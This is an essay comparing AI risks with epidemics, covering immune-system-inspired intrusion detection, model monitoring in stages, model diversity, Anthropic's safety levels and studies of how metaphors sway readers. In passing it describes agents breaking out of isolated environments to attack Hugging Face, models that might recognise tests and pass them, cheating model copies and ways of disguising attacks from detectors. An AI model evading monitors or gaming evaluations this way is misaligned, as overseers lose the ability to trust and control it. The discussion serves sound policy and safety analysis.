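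Patches also work differently from vaccines. A patch protects fully against one flaw and not at all against the next, while a vaccine often protects partly against related strains. Releasing a patch can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and then attack machines that still have it. Vaccinating some people doesn't make others easier to infect. However, a company can install a patch on millions of machines overnight and shut out those that lack it. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists security plans from October 2024 that include restricting staff devices that have missed critical updates.

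The formula assumes random mixing, so it can be badly wrong for a network with hubs. In the earlier network of 990 computers with 4 links each and 10 with 300, an infection persists if its spreading rate exceeds about 0.008. Patching only the 10 hubs raises that threshold to at least 0.25, because no remaining computer has more than 4 links. Random patching would have to cover about 97 per cent of the computers to achieve as much. Cohen's proposal to protect the accounts that shared the most programs was therefore a good one.

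A chatbot that runs on its maker's servers may have no threshold to work out, because the maker can change the service for every user at once. Anthropic planned to respond in this way to new jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Staff would retrain the filters on each new jailbreak or, if they could not do so immediately, add instructions to the model's prompt. The short warning that stopped nearly all infections in the mind virus experiments worked similarly, though new texts bred against it might get round it.

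Immunising some hosts protects the rest only if cases cause further cases. If chatbot personas mostly arise independently, making half of all users immune would roughly halve the number of cases but would not protect the other users. It also would not protect them from an attacker who chooses each target individually.

### Computer immune systems

The immune system can attack pathogens it has never encountered, partly because of how the body selects T cells, a type of white blood cell. Their receptors have largely random shapes, so some would bind to the body's own proteins. Before T cells leave the thymus, an organ in the chest, they encounter samples of these proteins, and those that bind strongly usually die. The survivors mostly don't react to the body's own proteins but do react to other things.

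The computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and three colleagues copied this process in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994). Their program generated random strings, discarded any that matched a piece of the data it was protecting, and kept the rest as detectors. If a detector later matched something in the data, the data had changed, perhaps because of a virus.

The method is wasteful because it discards most of the random strings it generates. If a random string has a 1 per cent chance of matching any given piece of data, about 460 detectors would miss only 1 per cent of altered pieces. But if the protected data has 500 pieces, only about one random string in 150 matches none of them, so the program has to generate about 70,000 strings to get 460 detectors. With 1,000 pieces, it would need over 10 million. The body also discards most of its developing T cells, but it makes them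 in enormous numbers.

Forrest and another group of colleagues used a simpler method in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They recorded a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open or read a file, and listed the short sequences that occurred in normal use. Several known attacks on an email program produced sequences not on the list. The idea of defining what is normal instead of listing every threat came from biology, but this method no longer needed random detectors or anything resembling a thymus.

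False alarms limit both methods. Suppose a company's computers run 10 million programs a day, of which 10 are attacks, and a detector catches every attack but wrongly flags one normal program in 10,000. Staff would get about 1,000 false alarms and 10 real ones, and would probably soon stop checking. The body makes such mistakes too, and persistent ones cause autoimmune disease. But it can usually replace a few healthy cells, whereas someone whose program is shut down by mistake may lose a day's work. Anil Somayaji and Forrest therefore built a system in 2000 that slowed a suspicious program down instead of stopping it. A single unusual action caused a delay too short to notice, while a long run of them nearly halted the program.

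The main difference is that the body's proteins stay largely the same for life, while software changes with every update, so each legitimate change can look foreign. The problem is worse for AI agents, because people use them for new tasks and want them to find new methods. Attackers can also study the detector. In 2002 David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed how to disguise an attack by padding it with harmless requests until the whole sequence looked normal. Some pathogens also mimic their host's proteins, but this mimicry evolves through selection over many generations.

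Anthropic's 2024 plans for monitoring its models reduce the cost of false alarms by checking in stages. A model that is cheap to run scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a more capable one. If each model wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless conversations it saw, and their mistakes were independent, a million harmless conversations would lead to 10,000 detailed checks but only about 100 false alarms. T cells usually need a second signal before they attack, which is a comparable safeguard, but engineers could design the two stages from the arithmetic alone.

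### Diversity

In 1970 about 85 per cent of American maize shared the same type of mitochondria. Seed companies had chosen it because it stopped the plants making pollen, so workers did not have to remove the pollen-bearing tassels by hand. A fungus whose toxin damaged those mitochondria then spread, and farmers lost about 15 per cent of the national crop. A mixed crop would have limited the damage, because the toxin would have hardly affected many of the plants the fungus landed on.

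Dan Geer and six other security specialists made the same argument about computers in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). Nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft Windows, so a single flaw could expose nearly all of them to the same worm. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. A trade association that included Microsoft's competitors published the report, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

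In the formula for immunisation, machines that run another system count as immune, so limiting a system to half of all machines would halve R0. That would stop a worm with an R0 of 1.8, but one with an R0 of 43 would still have an R0 of about 22 and would infect nearly every vulnerable machine. Against the faster worm, the limit would mainly keep the other half of the machines working.

Diversity also helps society more than it helps a single company. Suppose each system has an independent 10 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year. A company that uses one system for everything has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. If it divides its work among three systems, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one breach rises to 27 per cent. If an attacker needs to breach only one system, for example to steal a customer list held on all three, diversity makes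 the company less safe.

The calculation assumes that different systems fail independently, but different programs often don't. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran a million tests on each. The programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

The same question now arises for AI models, because thousands of services depend on a few of them. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Even models from different companies make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On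 one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent if they had picked at random among three wrong answers.

For other flaws, the choice of model matters a lot. A text about AI supremacy spread among agents running some models but not among those running others, and most of the known persona cases began with GPT-4o. To gain protection from diversity, a service therefore has to test whether its second model shares the particular flaw, because a model from a different company may still have it.

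Uniformity also makes a widely used model easier to correct than a field of maize. Farmers had to wait for new seed, but a developer can correct the model for everyone who gets it from the developer's servers. A bad correction reaches everyone just as fast. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved.

### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

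American laboratories that handle dangerous organisms use four biosafety levels, described in a manual from the government's health agencies. The level depends on factors such as how the organism spreads, how severe the disease is and whether a treatment exists. Each level adds precautions against the ways the organism could infect staff or escape. Anthropic (2023) describes its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as "modeled loosely" on this system.

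| Level | Biosafety: an example and typical precautions | AI Safety Level in 2023: abilities and precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless *E. coli*: handwashing and an ordinary bench | A chess program or a language model from 2018: none |
| 2 | *Salmonella*: gloves, restricted access, and cabinets for work that could create spray | Early signs of dangerous abilities: security against opportunistic thieves, and tests for warning signs |
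| 3 | Tuberculosis: sealed rooms with air drawn inwards | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or a limited ability to act autonomously: security against criminals, and release only after expert testing |
| 4 | Ebola: full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets | To be defined before Anthropic trained a level 3 model |

Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities were about to outstrip the precautions in place. The promise drew on a useful principle from biosafety, which is to decide, before there is pressure to release a product, what precautions each degree of danger requires. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research institute GovAI, frameworks of this kind later served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

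Anthropic also pointed out that the top biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher AI levels were meant for systems that nobody had built. A technician who identifies a sample as Ebola virus can look up its level, because others have already learned how it spreads and kills. Developers have to test a new model to find out what it can do, and the results depend on how they prompt it and what tools they give it. Anthropic tried to allow for this by treating a model as having any ability that further training could bring out for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost.

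Another difference is that AI companies build models for the public to use, while laboratories don't plan to release Ebola. Anthropic therefore needed one set of rules for storing a model and another for letting people use it, and biosafety offered little guidance for the second set.

The levels gradually became less central. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for each new level in advance, because the thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still uses the levels to describe protections the company already has. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include filters, access controls, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security for the weights. It found fixed lists of precautions too rigid for future abilities, so it now recommends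 that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low, and that outsiders judge the argument.

Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It would still delay a highly capable model if it had a significant lead, or if all its competitors had strong safety measures that it had not yet matched. It reasons that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Biosafety has no close parallel, because a laboratory that closes to repair its air filters doesn't make other laboratories more dangerous.

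Events in 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. One threshold is the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress compared with 2018 to 2024. Anthropic revised this definition again in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

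According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A document dated 9 November had put Anthropic's newest released model below the threshold but called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but laboratories don't choose their precautions by forecasting which viruses they will have in the following year.

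Biosafety precautions carried over to AI better than the biosafety levels did. Restricting access to a model's weights helps prevent theft, much as a sealed room helps prevent an organism's escape, and theft is a real danger with both weights and organisms. The levels depend on a catalogue of known organisms, and AI has no equivalent.

### Manheim and Byrnes on biological risk

In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024), David Manheim argues that the differences between biological risk and AI risk are more compelling than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences. AI could also do damage through computers, courts, governments and infrastructure, few of which were designed to withstand it. Health services have long experience of epidemics, and a treaty bans biological weapons, but remedies for AI were almost entirely theoretical when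 Manheim wrote. Doctors and laboratories also know what to report and to whom, while AI companies had no comparable standards.

Some of this has changed, as a 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. So the missing standards were a difference between institutions, which governments can build, rather than a permanent difference between germs and software. If AI lacks something that makes biosafety work, that may be a reason to create it.

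One reader objected that immunologists would hardly call their own field well understood. Manheim replied that they have accepted, though expensive, ways to test whether a vaccine is safe, whereas AI developers cannot verify that a system is safe without deploying it. This matters for safety levels because their reliability depends on the tests used to assign them.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to Manheim's general verdict on the analogy, for much the same reason that it makes no sense to ask whether AI is on the whole more like an alien or a dog. He thought Manheim should just have listed some differences between biological risk and AI risk, since each difference can invalidate only a particular point.

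For example, suppose someone argues that companies should publish the most powerful AI as soon as possible because spreading knowledge is always good. A critic asks whether it would be good to publish a recipe for a new pandemic. Byrnes worried that people would cite Manheim's title to dismiss this reply. That would be a mistake, because one example of knowledge that is harmful to spread refutes the claim that spreading knowledge is always good.

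Manheim answered that careful reasoners can separate the similarities from the differences, but that many people weren't doing so. He accepted particular comparisons, such as that countries may pursue AI, like biological weapons, without appreciating the danger of losing control. But he opposed the claim that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens. In his post, he also granted that similar strategies can sometimes be useful in both fields.

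Byrnes's rule makes Manheim's list more useful. AI could damage a wide range of things, so there is no single body to immunise. This counts against remedies that protect the victims, but not against keeping model weights secure, which acts on the source of the danger.

### Agents that plan and companies that answer for them

A virus in an isolated patient can't look for a way out, so a quarantine that works today will probably work tomorrow. Some AI agents can plan, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did after finding a way to communicate from supposedly isolated environments. Engineers who isolate such agents have to assume, as prison designers do, that they will search for gaps. But searching can also expose an intruder. Anthropic's 2024 plans include planting fake model weights, so that any attempt to reach them reveals the intruder.

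Quarantine also depends on time. If a disease always shows within two weeks, anyone still well two weeks after exposure doesn't have it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical news article, Anthropic now keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of most research on future models for 14 days. This resembles a quarantine, but a model has no incubation period, and its weights don't change during the 14 days. The delay helps only if people use it to study the model, and even then a model that recognised the tests might pass them, as Ofria's programs did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which fits better because both slow a self-reinforcing process.

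Unlike a pathogen, every commercial AI system has a maker who can change it, withdraw it or be sued for the damage it causes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and audits; outside evaluators working inside companies; and limits on how fast AI may improve itself and on the overall pace of development. All of these act on the makers. Freedom Bunker quotes a start-up founder, Brivael Le Pogam, who objects that everything would then depend on the regulator and that large companies would end up writing the rules. These are familiar problems of regulation, and biology doesn't help us solve them.

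Remedies that act on makers have limits too. A developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, and if agents ever copied themselves without permission, there might be nobody to sue because nobody controlled them. Remedies from epidemiology would then be more useful. The table applies the test to problems from earlier sections.

| Problem | Cause to act on | Borrowed remedy | Remedy through a maker or operator |
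|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction passes from agent to agent | Transmission | Protect the busiest agents first | Add a warning to every agent's instructions |
| Many copies of a model cheat independently | Shared weights and impossible tasks | Use several models, if they don't share the flaw | Correct the tasks and retrain the model |
| Someone could steal a model's weights | Access to the weights | Laboratory-style containment | Make the company liable for poor security |
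| An app holds users who would rather all leave together | The company's incentives and the fear of missing out | None that acts directly on these causes | Restrict addictive features, as Brown and Brooks propose |

Remedies borrowed from biology have been useful where they act on a cause that is also present in the technology, as with patches against worms and secure storage for weights. Biology is a poor guide where the danger comes from an agent that can plan or a company that profits. For most AI systems today, questioning the maker first is the quickest way to change what they do, but we would not get that idea from comparing AI with disease.

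## What the metaphors do to readers' judgement

Someone who hears AI compared with a disease may not think to question whoever made the AI. Critics who complain that analogies are treated as arguments suspect that listeners often infer more from a comparison than the speaker can support. Psychologists have tested a similar suspicion in experiments that described crime as a virus, among other metaphors.

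### A beast or a virus in Addison

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two people who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, and reform, such as better schools or less poverty.

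The researchers had already asked 28 other people how to deal with a literal beast or virus in a city. These people wanted to hunt the beast and kill or cage it. For the virus, they wanted to find the source, develop a vaccine and teach residents how to avoid it. If readers treat crime like the thing it is compared with, more of them should choose enforcement after reading "beast" than after reading "virus". Four more experiments, with people recruited online, varied how readers encountered the two words.

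| People recruited | How readers met the word | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 485 | Metaphor in several phrases | 74% | 56% |
| 347 | One word in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| 312 | Readers gave a synonym for the word, then read a report without it | 64% | 65% |
| 185 | One word in the first sentence | 40% | 22% |
| 190 | The same word in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

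In the last two experiments, people chose one of four issues to investigate, such as schools or the police, instead of proposing a solution. Thinking about a beast or a virus beforehand made no difference to their choice, and neither did reading the metaphor at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how readers interpret what follows. For example, the report in the later experiments said that the city's defence systems had weakened, which could describe either an illness or an attack.

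When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3 per cent of the students picked out the metaphor. Most chose the crime figures, which were identical in both versions. This suggests that the metaphor influenced students without their noticing, but the question allowed for only one main influence, so a student who knew that the metaphor had mattered a little could still have chosen the figures.

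### A failure to find the effect

The 2011 experiments did not directly compare the two metaphors with a neutral word. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a version that called crime a problem. They also wrote versions that left out the text's other suggestive phrases, such as the one about weakened defences. Readers ranked five measures, and the researchers counted how many of each reader's top two involved enforcement.

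In their largest experiment, with 1,026 Americans, the average was 1.05 after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem". They also found no effect of the metaphor in three smaller experiments, although these had too few people to rule out a small effect.

Reading about crime seemed to matter more than which word the report used. In two of the experiments, people ranked the measures before and after reading, and the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States, whichever word they had read. Part of that rise may come from a change in the question, which first asked about the country's ten largest cities and later about the city in the report.

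Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the result depended on how Steen and his colleagues had classified a single measure, which combined neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people had earlier rated it 59, but new raters gave it 37 in 2014. They pooled part of Steen's largest experiment with a new one, for a total of 876 people.

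In these data, 32 per cent of people who read "virus" chose neighbourhood watch, compared with 20 per cent of those who read "beast". If neighbourhood watch counts as enforcement, enforcement is more popular after "virus", by 61 per cent to 54, the opposite of the prediction. If it counts as reform, enforcement is more popular after "beast", by 34 per cent to 30. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if the metaphor had no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found a significant effect with a statistical model that also accounted for readers' sex, age and politics.

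A further experiment avoided the problem by offering only two choices, police patrols or changes to education. Among the 521 participants, 61 per cent of those who read "beast" chose patrols, compared with 53 per cent of those who read "virus". This is better evidence that the metaphor has an effect, but the gap is less than half the size of the 2011 gap. The earlier paper had also reported that the metaphor mattered more than political party. In the new experiment, party mattered far more than the metaphor, with 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats choosing patrols.

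### Which readers a metaphor affects

Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, found the original effect. They also cite their own work on political issues in Germany, where metaphors influenced only people who knew little about the subject. FORRT's database of repeated experiments has an entry for the Addison study, *Metaphors We Think With*, which lists the successful German replication but none of Steen's four experiments, so anyone who checked only that entry would overestimate how well the effect has replicated.

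Results on other subjects are also mixed. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (2021) reports no overall effect but an effect in some groups, such as right-wing participants. In *Exploring metaphor's communicative effects in reasoning on vaccination*, metaphors changed how understandable people found an argument but not whether they agreed with it.

*Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* reports two experiments on telephone fraud, a subject closer to technology. People read about loan fraud described as an enemy, a virus or an issue. The choice of word made no significant difference to their support for action against the fraud. In one of the experiments, "enemy" made the fraud seem more severe than "issue" did, but only to people who had never experienced such fraud.

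Together, these studies suggest that a metaphor can slightly change some readers' judgement, most likely those who know little about the subject. Many people know little about how AI systems work, so metaphors may influence them more on AI than on crime. But they may also have used a chatbot every day for a year, and that experience could affect their judgement more than a metaphor in an article.

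"Virus" also gives readers less guidance than "beast". In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky showed people both metaphors and asked them to match a crime programme to each. Participants chose enforcement for "beast" 87 per cent of the time and, judging by the overall total, for "virus" about 39 per cent of the time. The researchers later suggested that people also talk about fighting viruses. A writer who calls AI a virus therefore can't be sure whether readers will want to remove the causes of the problem or attack it.

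### Metaphors for AI, and the laws they bring to mind

In 2020, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues at Stanford had participants use what they believed was an AI travel assistant, introduced with different metaphors, such as a toddler or a trained professional. Human operators ran the assistant without knowing which metaphor each participant had seen. Participants rated it more highly when the metaphor had led them to expect less. A flattering metaphor can therefore lower people's opinion of a system once they have used it, an effect that would be missed if participants only read the metaphor. However, the study used a helpful assistant, so it doesn't show how "parasite" or "virus" would affect fear of AI or support for regulating it.

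A metaphor can affect what officials and courts decide even if it hardly changes the average reader's opinion. In a 2023 review, the legal researcher Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and described cases where the choice of analogy had influenced internet or AI law.

If a chatbot encourages someone's delusions, a lawyer who treats it as a product will ask whether it was defective and whether its maker should pay. A lawyer who treats it as a speaker will turn to free speech law, and comparing it to a therapist suggests a licensing board. Officials who treat the delusions as an infection may turn to a public health agency, which knows how to trace and isolate people but may have no power to inspect how a company trains its models. The first body to take the case will ask its usual questions.

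It is hard to measure how much of this the metaphor causes. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out that longer sentences for drug crimes accompanied President Reagan's "war on drugs", but politicians who already wanted longer sentences had good reason to talk about a war. Similarly, someone who wants strict controls on AI may choose the virus comparison for that reason.

### Products that look self-willed

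Organisms grow, feed and reproduce without anyone designing them, so when a writer describes a product as an organism, readers may assume that its behaviour comes from within and forget that a company designed it. *Darwin in the machine*, a 2025 study by the anthropologist Selin Nugent, examines this kind of language in three fields: evolutionary computing, which uses selection to solve engineering problems; Artificial Life, which includes simulations such as Tierra; and research on whether AI could destroy humanity. Nugent argues that biological terms encourage people to imagine AI systems as separate, autonomous individuals, and sometimes as a new species.

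Nugent accepts that evolution has long inspired useful computing. She asks researchers to think about the limits of such comparisons and to work with other disciplines to prevent misinformation about AI and evolution. She studied how researchers write, so her findings can't show how many readers this language misleads.

Biological metaphors can hide a company's decisions even when every fact is correct. "The app evolved to hold our attention" may be a fair summary of an app shaped by weekly tests, but it leaves out the people who chose what the tests measured.

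A writer can name the company without claiming that it intended the result. OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face, but it trained the model, launched the agents and was responsible for isolating them. A fair account has to include both the agents' unplanned behaviour and the company's part in it.

Biological language may also become more accurate. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini points out that living things use energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, while current AI systems pursue only goals that others assign to them. Hossaini nevertheless thinks digital systems could develop the kind of agency organisms have, even without being very intelligent, and considers this a nearer danger than superintelligence. If that happened, "organism" would be a reasonable description, and avoiding the word could hide the change.

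### The insult in "parasite"

In ancient comedy, the parasite who flattered his way to a free dinner could be likeable. Gullestad's example is the hero of Terence's *Phormio*, a charming rascal who outwits everyone and wins the invitation he wanted. The word became much harsher after biologists applied it to animals. In an 1879 lecture, the zoologist E. Ray Lankester described how an active crab or insect that took up a parasitic life could lose its legs, jaws and eyes until it was little more than a sac. He called this degeneration and warned that human societies could degenerate too.

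When people began calling each other parasites again, the word seemed to have the support of science. The Irish socialist James Connolly used it for capitalists in 1899, and the novelist Ayn Rand used it in 1961 when she attacked welfare. The Nazis used it to justify murder. Alfred Rosenberg, a leading Nazi writer, compared Jews to a barnacle that lives on crabs and insisted that this was "biological reality" rather than a moral judgement. A German military manual of 1944 argued that nobody can reform a parasite or compromise with it, and called for the extermination of the Jews.

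Calling an app a parasite is different from calling a persecuted group parasites, but that history is still a reason for care, because the comparison also needs a host, and the host is usually a person. Calling users "hosts" suggests that they had no part in what happened, and calling them "infected" suggests that they are a danger to others and that whatever they say is a symptom. But many of the people who posted on behalf of chatbot personas could explain why they did it. They thought they were helping a conscious being. Friends might also avoid someone they think of as infected, though there is no evidence that meeting a chatbot user passes on a persona.

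As far as anyone knows, these metaphors can't insult the software. They can insult a company's staff, but the staff can answer with evidence about what users gain and lose, which the argument about smartphones needed anyway. Users can't easily answer the suggestion that they are infected, because anything they say may look like another symptom.

The contempt in "parasite" may also help persuade readers. *The Double Framing Effect of Emotive Metaphors in Argumentation* (2021) reports that negative metaphors have an emotional effect on top of a metaphor's usual effect, but only when the feeling suits the topic. If that holds for technology, "parasite" will be most persuasive to readers who already dislike the company, who are also the least likely to ask for evidence of harm.

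### Rules for a writer

A writer who uses one of these comparisons should say what mechanism it refers to. "Spreads" could mean that a program copies itself, that people share a text, or that one company's update reaches everyone overnight. The writer should also name whoever could have prevented the result or can change it now, which will often be a company. Finally, the writer should state the difference that would invalidate readers' likely inference right next to the comparison, because they may never reach a later warning. For most comparisons with viruses, that difference is who or what makes the copies.

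| Tempting sentence | Plainer version |
|---|---|
| A parasitic AI is infecting vulnerable users | Some people post texts that make a chatbot act out a particular character, and others can choose to paste them into their own. Most known cases began with OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| The rogue agents spread their attack like a virus | About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, most of them after one posted a working method on a shared message board |
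| The leaked model will spread like a virus | The company can't recall the copies, but each one does nothing until a person or an agent runs it |
| We are merging with AI | Many people now depend on AI for tasks they used to do themselves |

The Addison experiments also suggest giving the facts first, since the metaphor had no effect when it came last. This is only one result, and none of the crime experiments tested whether stating a comparison's limits reduces its influence, but giving the facts first and stating the limits both take little effort.

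A comparison that has become an ordinary name needs less care. "Computer virus" has had its own definition for decades, and few readers now take it to mean a biological infection. With a newer comparison, the writer can delete it and see what the reader loses. Deleting it from an account of leaked weights loses almost nothing, but deleting it from an account of the Code Red worm also removes the equation that describes how fast the worm spread.
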